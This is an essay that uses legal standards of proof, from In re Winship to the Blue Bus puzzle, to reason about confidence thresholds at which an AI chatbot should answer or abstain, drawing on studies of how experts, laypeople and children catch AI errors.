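The US Supreme Court case *In re Winship* (1970) concerned a 12-year-old boy accused of stealing $112 from a pocketbook. The juvenile court judge found the theft more likely than not but admitted that it might not have been proved beyond reasonable doubt. The boy faced up to six years' confinement, and the Supreme Court held that he had a right to the criminal standard.

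Justice Harlan cited Kaplan in this case, and his separate opinion explains why the standards differ. In a lawsuit over money, he wrote, a mistaken verdict for the defendant is generally no worse than a mistaken verdict for the plaintiff, so a preponderance of the evidence is enough. In a criminal case, it is far worse to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one. On this reasoning, the standard depends on how much worse one error is than the other, rather than on the amount at stake. This explains why American courts apply the same standard to a billion-dollar contract dispute as to an unpaid plumbing bill, but require much stronger proof for a $112 theft.

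In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the US Supreme Court required clear and convincing evidence, the middle standard of proof, to commit someone to a mental hospital indefinitely. It found a preponderance of the evidence too low a standard because a wrongful commitment injures the individual far more than it could benefit the state. It also rejected proof beyond reasonable doubt, even though the person might lose as much liberty as a prisoner. Someone with a severe mental illness who goes free without treatment still suffers, so wrongly letting a person go free does more harm than it does in a criminal trial. Doctors and relatives can also notice a wrongful commitment and get it reversed.

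The same two considerations, how badly someone needs help and whether anyone will catch a mistake, matter for AI thresholds too.

The court also reasoned that psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that the state might never be able to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. This reason fits the calculation less well, because the threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is, not on how often the evidence reaches it. If leaving people untreated is bad enough to justify a threshold of 0.8, the threshold would be 0.8 even if psychiatrists were nearly always certain. The difficulty of proof does determine how many people a high standard would leave untreated, just as it determines a system's coverage.

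Lawyers often assume that the two errors cost the same throughout civil law. Hazel (2024), in *Asymmetric Error Costs in Civil Law*, shows that American courts have recognised many exceptions, including deportation, the termination of parental rights, the withdrawal of life support and, in some states, fraud. Hazel finds four common signs that a wrongful finding of liability costs more than a wrongful denial:

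- it threatens someone's liberty or another important constitutional right
- it causes serious and permanent harm
- it takes away an important right that the person already had
- it leaves a stigma

A list like this would help a company estimate error penalties more than the phrase "high-stakes" would, because each item is about the effect of one particular error.

Hazel also argues that when one kind of error is worse than the other, courts rely too much on raising the standard of proof, which is the least reliable remedy because jurors struggle to understand the differences between standards. In *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a 1964 libel case, the Supreme Court raised the standard, but it also required the plaintiff to prove that the statement was false, protected false statements about public officials unless the speaker knew they were false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and had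 appeal judges review the facts for themselves. AI developers also have alternatives to raising the cut-off, such as having a second system or a person check certain answers. Software can apply a cut-off of 0.95 more exactly than any juror could, but if the confidence scores are badly calibrated, raising the cut-off may be just as unreliable as raising the standard of proof.

### Whether serious allegations need stronger proof

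Some also advise that serious claims need stronger evidence. Judges in Britain, Canada and Australia have disagreed about what this means in civil cases.

The House of Lords case *In re H. and Others (Minors)* (1995) concerned a girl's unproved allegation that her mother's partner had sexually abused her, and whether the younger children in the family were likely to suffer harm. Lord Nicholls held that the civil standard was the balance of probabilities, the British term for a preponderance of the evidence. He added, in a passage that the case note *Evidence allowed* quotes, that a more serious allegation is less likely to be true and so should have stronger evidence behind it.

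A court can need much stronger evidence for a less likely allegation without using a higher threshold. Suppose the court must find an allegation more likely than not, which is a threshold of just over 0.5. Before hearing any evidence, it thinks one kind of allegation has a 1 in 5 chance of being true and another has a 1 in 50 chance. To meet the threshold for the first, the evidence must be more than 4 times as probable if the allegation is true as if it is false. For the second, it must be more than 49 times as probable.

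Some lawyers nevertheless took Lord Nicholls to mean that the standard itself rises with the seriousness of the allegation. The House of Lords rejected that reading in *Re B* (2008), while confirming the standard he had set. Family Law's *Standard of proof in care proceedings is balance of probabilities* (2008) reports Baroness Hale as saying that neither the seriousness of the allegation nor the seriousness of its consequences should affect the standard. Serious events are not always rarer than trivial ones, and the case note *In re B (Children)* records the remark that there is "no logical or necessary connection between seriousness and probability".

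A year later, the UK Supreme Court's *S-B (Children)* (2009) dealt with a baby injured by one of his parents. The trial judge had put the chance that it was the father at 60% and the mother at 40%, without deciding which of them was responsible. The Supreme Court ordered a new hearing and said it was wrong to raise the standard of proof because the allegation was grave.

In English child protection law, the seriousness of a harm has no effect on the standard for past events, but the court treated predictions differently. According to the case note *In re S-B (Children)*, the more serious a possible future harm is, the less likely it has to be to justify acting to prevent it. This is the opposite of the common advice about AI, but it fits the mountainside example, where the danger of doing nothing lowers the threshold.

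The Supreme Court of Canada took the same view of past events in *F.H. v. McDougall* (2008), a civil case about sexual assault. An appeal court had overturned a finding of liability partly because the trial judge hadn't tested the evidence against a standard "commensurate with the allegation", according to the ODG archive, a collection of legal case notes. The Supreme Court unanimously restored the finding. York University's *Only One Civil Standard of Proof* (2008) explains that Canadian and British courts had until then tended to demand a higher probability, or clearer evidence, when an allegation carried a stigma. Justice Rothstein, who wrote the judgment, also objected to a higher standard on practical grounds, because he thought people could easily understand a standard of 51% but not one of 60% or 70%.

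Australia has kept a more flexible approach, which dates from *Briginshaw v. Briginshaw* (1938). The High Court repeated the main passage of *Briginshaw* in *Locke v. Locke* (1956), a case about adultery. A court must reach "reasonable satisfaction", which depends on how serious the allegation is, how inherently unlikely the event is, and how grave the consequences of the finding would be. The formal standard is still the balance of probabilities.

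*Briginshaw* combines how unlikely an event is with the consequences of finding that it happened, but an AI designer should keep the two separate. The confidence estimate should account for how unlikely the event is, while the consequences should affect the threshold, since they can't change the probability that a past event happened. Suppose a system is 0.8 confident that a patient has a rare disease. If the system is well calibrated, that figure already accounts for the rarity, and raising the threshold because the disease is rare would count the same fact twice. If the system tends to give rarity too little weight, the solution is to correct its confidence.

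### What judges and jurors take the standards to mean

A standard expressed in words can vary a great deal even when nobody intends it to. *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* cites surveys and mock-jury studies in which both lawyers and members of the public differed widely over what "reasonable doubt" means. As a result, one defendant may go to prison and another go free on nearly identical facts.

Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, describes an even wider spread among judges. Monahan and Silver asked judges how likely it had to be that a person was dangerous before they would authorise a short involuntary hospital stay, and the answers ranged from 1% to 56%. More emphatic wording doesn't necessarily help. Kagehiro found that mock jurors gave essentially the same verdicts whether their instructions said "very likely" or "extremely likely". The different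 thresholds of GPT-4o and Gemma suggest that a developer who writes "answer only if you are very confident" in a prompt will have similar trouble.

Some of this variation comes from disagreement about how bad each kind of error is. Jellema also reports a study in which Scurich and John asked former psychiatric patients and psychiatrists about physical restraints. The median former patient thought one unnecessary use of restraints was as bad as 141 failures to use them when they were needed. The median psychiatrist thought one such failure was as bad as seven unnecessary uses. In Kaplan's formula, these answers give thresholds of about 99% and 12.5%. Both groups knew restraints well, so more information about the stakes probably wouldn't have made them agree.

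People's thresholds can also shift while they are hearing a case. In three studies reported in *The dynamics of reasonable doubt*, Scurich (2012) gave mock jurors evidence piece by piece and tracked both how likely they thought it was that the defendant was guilty and the implicit threshold at which they would convict. The threshold fell when new evidence made guilt seem more likely and rose when it made guilt seem less likely. Both shifts made a close case feel less close, and jurors whose thresholds shifted more tended to be more confident in their verdicts.

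This supports Tribe's worry about letting jurors set the standard while they decide the case. Language models may not do the same thing, but a system that estimates the stakes of each question can easily guard against it by making the estimate before it produces a candidate answer, so that an attractive answer can't influence the estimate.

### Standards that change what people do

Kaplow has a broader objection to the usual reasoning about standards of proof, which is that the standard affects who ends up in court. Harlan takes the people in court as given and compares the mistakes that could be made about them. A lower standard deters some people from harmful acts, because they are more likely to face a penalty. It also discourages harmless acts by people who fear being punished by mistake, which Kaplow calls chilling.

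In one of his examples, a slightly lower standard raises the expected penalty for a harmful act from 100 to 110, which deters people who would have gained between 100 and 110 from the act. If each act does 300 of harm, society gains about 195 for each one deterred (300 minus the 105 or so that the person would have gained). The same change raises the expected penalty for a harmless act from 10 to 12, and society loses about 11 for each harmless act this discourages. With these numbers, lowering the standard is worthwhile unless it discourages about 18 or more harmless acts for each harmful one it deters. The calculation does not use the probability that a particular defendant is guilty.

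A higher standard of proof can even lead courts to punish more innocent people. If it weakens deterrence, people commit more crimes, the police carry out more investigations, and more innocent people become suspects. Each innocent suspect is less likely to be convicted than before, but the increase in their number can outweigh that.

Only part of this applies to AI. Potential criminals respond to the standard of proof, but a chatbot's threshold doesn't change how two medicines interact. Kaplow treats decisions about future conduct, such as whether to approve a drug, as closer to a doctor's choice of treatment, where the main task is to weigh the harms and benefits of each outcome. Most questions to a chatbot seem to be of this kind. An exception is a system that helps officials detect benefit fraud, because claimants can respond to its threshold. A low threshold might deter honest claims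 as well as fraudulent ones.

Users of ordinary chatbots can still change their behaviour, mainly in what they ask and how carefully they check the answers. Among the 1,000 questions in the earlier table, the system gives 57 wrong answers at a threshold of 0.75 and 12 at 0.9. Suppose users of the 0.75 system know that it makes mistakes and catch four-fifths of them, missing about 11. If users of the 0.9 system trust it enough to stop checking, they miss all 12, and the system also withholds 255 more right answers. Real users may hardly adjust at all, but a developer that raises a threshold for safety should measure how many errors users act on, as well as how many the system makes.

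Abstaining can also change which questions people ask the system. People who often see "I don't know" in reply to medical questions may stop asking them, including ones the system could have answered well, or may take them to a less careful system. Either way, abstaining does more harm than is apparent from a single conversation.

### Fixed tiers or a threshold for each question

If the stakes vary so much, the threshold could vary too. The legal scholar Lillquist argued in 2002 that the vagueness of "reasonable doubt" is useful because it lets jurors adapt the standard to each case. The same phrase applies to murder and to making burglary tools, and to penalties from a fine to life in prison. According to Jellema, Lillquist considers a variable standard better than a fixed one if the ideal standard differs widely between cases and the people applying it don't stray far from that ideal.

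Jellema finds that preventive detention easily passes the test of variety. Holding someone for three days to prevent a murder might justify a standard of 9%, while holding someone for two years to prevent an assault that leaves the victim mostly unharmed might require 91%. AI also passes, since the penalties in UtilityBench correspond to thresholds from about 0.07 to 0.99 if abstaining carries no penalty.

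Accuracy is harder to establish. Lillquist was optimistic about jurors, partly because the legal system had long used a vague standard, but that shows only that lawyers tolerate it. Small disagreements about values can also have large effects. Jellema reports that people who agree that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal can arrive at standards from 55% to 95%, depending on how they value correct verdicts. For AI, UtilityBench's student judges checked only the order of the penalties, not their size.

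The main alternative is a small number of fixed tiers, perhaps 0.5 for trivia, 0.75 for general advice and 0.9 for medicine and law. Tiers are crude, but they reduce the average score surprisingly little. Suppose a system's confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and drug questions, which have an error penalty of 19 and an ideal threshold of 0.95, are placed in the 0.9 tier. The system then answers the 5% of drug questions where its confidence is between 0.9 and 0.95, when it should abstain. It loses an average of 0.5 points on each of these, or 0.025 points per drug question overall.

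Suppose that a system which calculates a separate penalty for every question mistakes the drug question for trivia and applies a threshold of 0.5. It answers 45% of such questions when it should decline, and loses an average of 4.5 on each, or about 2 per drug question. That is 81 times the loss from the crude tier. If the system made this mistake on more than about one drug question in 80, it would do worse than the tier even if it calculated every other penalty perfectly. A system with tiers can also put a question in the wrong tier, but recognising that a question is about drugs should be easier than estimating how much harm a wrong answer would do.

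Tiers are also more predictable. A user can learn that a system is strict about medicine, and a deployer can plan for how many questions the system will pass to staff. When a system calculates every threshold separately, rewording a question might change the estimated stakes and make the system abstain instead of answering. Jellema raises the same concern about variable legal standards, which can lead courts to treat like cases differently. Tiers produce odd results too, but only near the boundaries between tiers, where a developer can look for them.

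Three tiers are easier to audit than a different threshold for every question. An auditor can collect several hundred answers with confidence just above each tier's cut-off and count how many are wrong. If every question has its own threshold, the auditor also has to judge whether each penalty was reasonable, and a company could defend almost any wrong answer by saying the system had rated the stakes as low.

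Stoffelmayr and Diamond, whose proposals Jellema discusses, suggest compromises such as giving jurors a narrow range, for example 0.87 to 0.92, or dividing the existing standards more finely. Some American courts instead list what jurors should consider when deciding whether a person is "likely" to reoffend, including how serious the harm would be and whether anyone could successfully intervene. An AI system could similarly start from a fixed tier, adjust the threshold by a few points, and record its reasons.

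A narrow range wouldn't help the hiker, though. Tiers based only on subject would group the mountainside and pharmacy cases together, even though the first needs a threshold of about 0.13 and the second about 0.98. Tiers would work better if they also depended on whether the user can get help elsewhere. The system often can't tell this from the wording of a question, but it can ask before it abstains.

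## Adjusting the threshold to the audience

The same wrong answer can harm some people much more than others. If a chatbot wrongly says that a restaurant dish contains no peanuts, most diners will hardly care, but someone with a severe allergy could die. An error penalty of 1 for most diners and 99 for the allergic one gives thresholds of 0.5 and 0.99.

Readers also differ in how likely they are to notice a wrong answer. An error that nobody believes does little harm, so the threshold can be lower for readers who reliably catch mistakes.

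### The effective penalty

Suppose a wrong answer about a drug costs 9 when the reader believes it, and a specialist catches two thirds of wrong answers at no cost. Catching an error leaves the specialist no worse off than silence would, so only the other third do harm. The effective penalty is 9 × 1/3, or 3, and the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.75. For a reader who catches a share k of errors, the threshold is

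t = (1 − k)L/(1 + (1 − k)L)

The threshold falls slowly at first as readers catch more of the system's errors. If they catch a third, it drops only from 0.9 to 0.86, and they would have to catch eight in nine to bring it down to 0.5.

Checking usually takes effort, and a specialist who checks every answer has to check the right ones as well as the wrong ones. If the effort of each check subtracts c from the payoff, answering is worth p − 3(1 − p) − c on average and the threshold becomes (3 + c)/4. The threshold rises to 0.8 when c is 0.2, and to 0.9 when c is 0.6, which is the threshold for someone who never checks. A specialist who can see the system's confidence does better by checking selectively. Each check prevents an average loss of 6(1 − p), so when c is 0.2, checking is worthwhile only if confidence is below about 0.97.

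Over-trust is a bigger problem because it is harder to see. If a company assumes that specialists catch two thirds of errors and they really catch one third, the effective penalty is 6, not 3. The company expects an answer at a confidence of 0.8 to gain 0.2 on average, but it loses 0.4. Specialists can also be too suspicious. If they catch two thirds of errors but also reject a fifth of right answers, the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.79.

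### How many errors specialists catch

Two thirds is close to a figure measured in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies et al., 2026). In that study, 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions. They first answered alone, then saw an answer with sources from an AI system called CORA and could revise their own. When a physician had been right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time.

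That average combines two very different rates. Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought none of CORA's citations supported its wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought at least one did. With a penalty of 9 for an error that the reader believes, those rates correspond to thresholds of 0.42 and 0.85. There were only 48 cases, and the physicians judged the citations themselves, so some may have found a citation convincing because they already doubted their own answer. The 64.6% probably also overstates how often physicians resist a wrong answer. They had committed to an answer before they saw CORA's, which most people who ask a chatbot never do, and the figure leaves out everyone who didn't know the answer to begin with.

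*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did much worse. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. If 19.8% and 45.5% were catch rates, a penalty of 9 would imply thresholds of 0.88 and 0.83. Experience helped, but not nearly enough to justify a threshold of 0.75. An error rate of 12 in 40 after a perfect start is artificial, though radiologists might not be more alert to a system that made fewer mistakes.

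The difficulty of checking an answer matters as well as the reader's experience. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a system more as its output gets harder to verify. Specialists may therefore do the least checking on the answers that are hardest to verify.

Expertise has another effect, which pushes the threshold up. Specialists often know the answer already, so a right answer from the system gains them little and a wrong one may talk them out of the truth. Chanda's physicians were right 70.8% of the time alone. When they were wrong and CORA was right, they switched to its answer 64.3% of the time. Suppose that physicians and the system make their mistakes independently, and that every wrong final decision is equally bad. Showing the answer then improves decisions on average when

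p × 0.292 × 0.643 > (1 − p) × 0.708 × 0.354

or when confidence is above about 0.57. For a physician who is right 90% of the time alone but just as easy to persuade, the threshold is 0.83. This would fit the finding in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* that AI suggestions significantly improved the diagnoses of less-experienced physicians but not those of specialists. "The user is an expert" is therefore not enough reason to lower a threshold. It depends on whether the expert resists wrong answers better than a novice does, and by how much.

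### How lay readers take an AI's uncertainty

Most chatbot users have no specialist knowledge of what they ask about. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports Wharton business school research in which people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time. If users catch the other 20%, a threshold of 0.9 falls only to 0.88.

People might catch more errors if they knew how unsure the system was. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 301 American adults each read 40 answers with explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Their scores reflect how often they gave a right answer a higher estimate than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on this measure. People reading the models'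 ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60, so they missed most of the information in the models' confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

The researchers then had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". These hedges strongly affected people's estimates. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the hedge matched the model's confidence, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones. But people's own final answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Few people knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one, and when they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, against 39% for the answers they rejected. The test made them pick an option, though. A person who can wait or ask somebody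 else benefits from recognising a doubtful answer even without knowing the right one.

A much larger experiment found a far weaker effect. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American AI users a single chatbot answer about houseplants, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were badly wrong, including a starting dose five times too high. Most participants saw a sign of the system's confidence, such as a label reading high or low, a figure of 85% or 30%, or a change in wording. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence ones at 3.62. Whether the answer was right made about the same small difference.

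The most likely explanation for the conflict is that Steyvers's participants saw dozens of hedges and could compare them, while Warren's saw one indicator once. Regular chatbot users would also see many hedges, but spread over weeks and mixed in with their other reading.

People also disagree about what confidence means. In interviews with eight users, Warren and colleagues found that some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from its source. One thought a confident system had already done the checking: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". A high confidence label makes a reader like this less likely to catch errors. In a different setting, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) similarly reports that participants had more confidence in the AI with one uncertainty display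 than in a baseline condition (3.52 against 3.24 out of 5), and less confidence in their own answers.

Few studies directly compare experts with lay readers, and those are small. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated chatbots' answers to health questions. Laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. With Gemini, laypeople tended to trust the answers that physicians rated as more accurate. Fifteen raters are too few to settle much, but the ChatGPT result suggests that testing an answer on experts may not show how the public will read it.

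### Children

Confident wording may appeal to children in particular. Scientific American reports that by the age of three or four, children prefer to learn from people who are accurate, confident and well informed. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 115 children and teenagers built their own chatbots and set how certain each one sounded, from 1 to 3. The average was 2.68 for elementary schoolers, 2.62 for middle schoolers and 2.29 for high schoolers. The three groups worked in different settings with different lessons, so age may not explain the difference. Some middle schoolers built chatbots to give wrong answers on purpose, and one of these students still called such chatbots trustworthy because they did what they were meant to do.

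Children don't always trust machines. In *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, Murugavel and Girouard asked 125 children aged 7 to 14 whom they would trust on health questions. The children chose doctors over chatbots 98% of the time, but adults in general over chatbots only 60% of the time. Ozturk and colleagues also cite research in which school-age children were more sceptical than adults of robots that made mistakes.

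None of this evidence gives a catch rate for children, so any number would be a guess. There is still a reasonable case for a high threshold when a child can easily ask an adult, because the child then loses little if the system doesn't answer. The case is weaker for a child who is asking a chatbot because they are afraid to ask an adult. Hedges may be worth keeping for children too. Ozturk and colleagues describe a study by Li and colleagues in which learners adopted wrong answers less often when a chatbot expressed uncertainty.

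### Speaking to everyone at once

An AI system often has no information about the person it is answering. Scientists who speak in public have the same problem. They can't be certain, so they have to decide how much evidence is enough to assert something, and this depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong. Philosophers call this reasoning the argument from inductive risk. In *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication* (2015), the philosopher Stephen John accepts that the argument bears on what speakers owe their listeners, but denies that it applies to public communication.

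A doctor advising one patient can find out what that patient fears and adjust, but a scientist on the news has thousands of listeners with different values and can't fit a claim to each of them. John (2019), in *Epistemic risk paternalism*, uses the term "epistemic risk misalignment" for the problem that experts decide how much risk of error to accept using values their audience may not share. John therefore argues for a fixed, high standard. Suppose three listeners would want a claim to be at least 60%, 75% and 95% likely before they acted on it. If scientists assert only what is at least 95% likely, all three can rely on what they hear. If scientists use 75%, the third listener may unknowingly act on a claim that falls short of their own standard. A standard that varied with each scientist's values would be worse, because listeners couldn't tell how likely a claim had to be before a scientist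 would assert it.

The obvious objection to a high standard is that it withholds useful warnings. John's case study is neonicotinoids, insecticides that may harm bees. Suppose the evidence makes harm 70% likely. A farmer who would lose a crop by giving up the insecticide may want to be 90% sure first, so silence suits the farmer. A beekeeper who could cheaply move the hives would want a warning at 30%, and may lose their bees without one. Although a high standard is fixed, it isn't neutral, because it favours whoever would lose more from a false alarm.

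Scientists could reply that they can still tell the beekeeper the harm is "70% likely" without asserting that it is real, and a chatbot can do the same. This is a good partial answer, but it relies on listeners distinguishing a qualified claim from a flat one, which the participants in Warren's experiment barely did. John's argument is convincing as a rule for flat assertions to an unknown public, but using it to decide when to say nothing at all would leave some people without a warning they need.

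Another option for a mixed audience is to average the penalties. If half the readers are laypeople with a penalty of 9 and half are specialists with an effective penalty of 3, the average is 6 and the threshold is 0.86. Averaging the two thresholds instead would give 0.83, which is too low. If four fifths of the readers are laypeople, the threshold is 0.89, so a few specialists hardly change it. Averaging the penalties can still benefit one group while harming the other. With an even split and an answer at a confidence of 0.87, each specialist gains 0.48 and each layperson loses 0.30. John's fixed standard would prevent that loss, but it would also keep the answer from the specialists.

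The argument for a single standard applies best to features such as an automatic summary above search results, if everyone who types the same question sees the same text. A chatbot talks to one person at a time, so it may be able to find out who is asking.

### How a system could tell who is asking

The setting is usually the best evidence of who is asking. A deployer that puts a model behind a hospital's staff login knows that members of the public can't easily reach it, and can set the threshold to suit staff so that the model doesn't have to guess its audience. But porters and consultants may use the same login, and a dermatologist who asks about heart drugs is asking about something outside their specialty.

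Users can also state their role, but some will lie or exaggerate. Suppose the system lowers its threshold from 0.9 to 0.75 for anyone who claims to be a doctor. An answer with 0.8 confidence is worth 0.2 on average to a real doctor who catches two thirds of errors, but −1 to a layperson. On such answers, the lower threshold does more harm than good unless real doctors outnumber impostors by more than five to one.

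A user's false claim about their profession matters less here than it does for safety refusals. Someone who poses as a chemist to get a recipe for a nerve agent endangers other people, while someone who poses as a doctor to get less certain answers mostly risks being misled themselves, and has in effect chosen their own threshold. This argument fails if they are asking on behalf of a child or a patient. Checking medical licences would stop most impostors, but it would also tie doctors' names to their questions, some of which are about their own illnesses.

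The remaining option is to infer expertise from the conversation. In the earlier table of 1,000 questions, a layperson loses 150 points if the system treats them as a specialist and uses a threshold of 0.75 instead of 0.9. A specialist who catches two thirds of errors loses 120 points if treated as a layperson. The lower threshold is therefore worthwhile once the system estimates a chance of about 56% or more that the user is a specialist. If specialists catch errors only as often as the very experienced radiologists did, they lose only 34 points under the stricter threshold, and the required chance rises to about 81%.

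Models may respond to the wrong signals from users. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), which evaluates how language models communicate risk, cites a finding by Jackson and colleagues that models are less likely to explain probabilities when a user sounds anxious or the situation is more severe, though those users may need the explanation most. A system that infers expertise from vocabulary or spelling could similarly withhold answers more often from a surgeon who writes English as a second language than from a fluent amateur. The surgeon would have no way of knowing that other people were getting more answers.

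Unequal treatment can be wrong even when the guess about expertise is right. People with less education may be less able to pay for a professional, so getting no answer harms them more. With a penalty of 9 for a wrong answer and 2 for abstaining, the threshold for a layperson is (9 − 2)/10, or 0.7, which is lower than the specialist's 0.75. A system that adjusted only for expertise would set this person's threshold at 0.9 and withhold answers they needed.

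Inference also raises privacy concerns. To estimate how well someone will catch errors, the system has to guess their occupation, education, age or state of mind, which they may not have agreed to reveal. A company that stores these guesses could use them for other purposes.

The threshold depends on what will happen if the answer is wrong, not on who the user is, so the system can ask whether the user is able to check the answer and what they plan to do with it. A nurse with a drug manual and a patient with the leaflet from the packet may both be able to catch a wrong dose. But people may still overrate their ability to catch errors. MIT's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes a four-week study of 67 people who judged news items with a chatbot's help. By the end, their ability to spot fake news without it had fallen by 15 percentage points, yet about a quarter of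 them thought they were improving. A developer should therefore use tests of similar users to estimate how often users will catch a wrong answer, and repeat those tests as people get used to the system.

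## When high confidence is not enough to answer

The calculations so far do not depend on where the confidence score came from. Lawyers and philosophers have long argued about cases in which the source seems to matter, because most people would not find against the defendant even though the probability is high enough to meet the standard of proof.

### The bus and the gatecrashers

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, compare two versions of a case in which a court must decide whether a bus that caused harm belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In one, an eyewitness who is right about 70% of the time identifies the bus as the company's. In the other, there is no eyewitness, but everyone agrees that the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. In both versions, the probability that the bus was the company's is 0.7, which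 exceeds the civil standard of just over 0.5. Courts will accept the eyewitness's testimony, but they typically won't find against the company on its market share alone.

In a similar puzzle from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, 1,000 people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid, and no tickets show who did. Each spectator is 50.1% likely to be a gatecrasher, yet it would be odd if the organisers could sue one at random and win. The problem remains at higher probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* describes a version in which 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard kill a guard, and nobody knows which prisoner took no part. A court that convicted a prisoner at random would be right 99% of the time.

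### What the statistics lack

Enoch and his co-authors argue that statistical evidence doesn't track the truth about the particular case. They call a belief "sensitive" if the person most probably wouldn't have held it if it had been false. If the bus had belonged to a rival company, the witness would probably have said so, and the court would have decided differently. But Blue Bus would still have owned 70% of the buses, so a court that relied on market share would have found against it anyway.

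Other philosophers, including Thomson, Moss and several others, think a verdict requires knowledge, which a high probability can't supply by itself. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, Thomson (1986) imagines two men who independently fire shotguns at a third. Of the 100 pellets, 95 come from one of the men, Tice, and a single pellet kills the victim. The probability that Tice fired it is 0.95, but a jury that convicted him of murder on this basis would be right only by luck. Thomson thinks the jury needs evidence that is causally linked to his guilt, in the way that a taxi looks red to a witness because it is red.

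The legal scholar Dale Nance thinks the problem is that the evidence is too thin. He argues that a court should have all the evidence a conscientious investigation would be expected to produce, and someone who sues Blue Bus with only its market share as evidence may not have looked very hard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this explanation works less well for the rodeo and the prison yard, where there is no more evidence to find and nobody is to blame for that.

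Some scholars reply that a rational decision requires only a probability, and that people's discomfort is a bias in favour of familiar kinds of evidence. They argue that eyewitnesses are often unreliable and that courts would make fewer mistakes if they used good statistics. Enoch and colleagues accept much of this, even though they have their own account of what statistical evidence lacks. They ask readers which legal system they would choose for their children to live under: one that convicts only on sensitive evidence or knowledge, or one that doesn't require this but convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism.

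Their own defence of the courts is about incentives. Suppose 98% of the people in a stadium are gatecrashers and courts will convict on that figure alone. A man at the gate knows he will be convicted whether or not he buys a ticket, so the law gives him no reason to buy one.

### A diagnosis without any questions

Suppose an adult tells a chatbot they have a sore throat and asks what is causing it. In this patient's population, 92% of sore throats are viral and 8% are bacterial. The chatbot replies "You have a virus" without asking any questions. Its confidence of 0.92 is perfectly calibrated and exceeds the threshold of 0.9 set by an error penalty of 9, so it was right to answer under the rule in the earlier sections.

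But the system would have given the same reply to a patient with a bacterial infection. If eight out of 100 patients have one, it misses all eight and gets the other 92 patients right. A system that questioned each patient might also get 92 right, but miss only two bacterial infections and wrongly report six. If a false alarm does one unit of harm and a missed infection does ten, the first system's mistakes do 80 units of harm and the second's do 26. Sensitivity can therefore matter even to someone who cares only about results, because a system that relies on population rates gets every unusual case wrong, and those cases may be the dangerous ones.

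The reply also misleads the patient about its basis. In another of Thomson's examples, Bert holds five of the 100 tickets in a lottery, and Alfred tells him to throw them away because he "knows" they will lose. Alfred is 95% likely to be right. But Bert will assume Alfred has inside information, when Alfred knows only the odds, which Bert already knew. Similarly, a patient who reads "You have a virus" will assume the system worked this out from something about them. The system could avoid this by saying "About nine in ten sore throats are viral, but I don't know anything about yours yet," which also invites the patient to mention the fever.

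If the patient had nothing to add and there was nobody else to ask, it would be reasonable to act on the 92%. Courts have sometimes relied on probabilities in the same way. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), several companies had sold the same harmful drug and nobody could tell whose product had injured the plaintiff, so the court used market shares to assign liability. But the chatbot could have gotten better evidence by asking one question.

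Some defenders of probability in law would lower the probability when the evidence is thin. This makes some sense in court, where a plaintiff whose only evidence is a market share may be hiding something less helpful. The patient isn't hiding anything, since the system never asked. Given the information the system has, 0.92 is the correct figure, and lowering it would make the system less well calibrated. It is better to leave the confidence alone and add a second test of whether any easily obtained evidence that could change what the system does is still missing.

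### When to ask or search first

The value of information is how much a decision improves, on average, when the decision-maker learns something first. Suppose the chatbot can ask about fever, cough and swollen glands. Of every 100 patients, 80 have no signs of a bacterial infection, and 79 of these have a virus. The other 20 have such signs, and only 13 of them have a virus.

If the system answers "virus" to everyone, it gains 92 points and loses 72 (8 × 9), an average of 0.20 per patient. If it asks first, it can answer the 80 and send the 20 to a doctor, gaining 79 points and losing 9, an average of 0.70. Even after subtracting 0.05 per patient for the time and annoyance of the question, asking averages 0.65, compared with 0.20 for answering at once and 0 for abstaining. Some users will give up when a chatbot questions them, but asking remains the best policy unless more than about 69%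 of all users leave with nothing.

Missing evidence doesn't always matter. If learning the patient's age could only move the system's confidence to 0.91 or 0.93, it would answer "virus" either way, and asking would waste time. The demand for complete evidence should therefore cover only what might change the system's response by enough to justify asking, rather than everything a thorough doctor would record.

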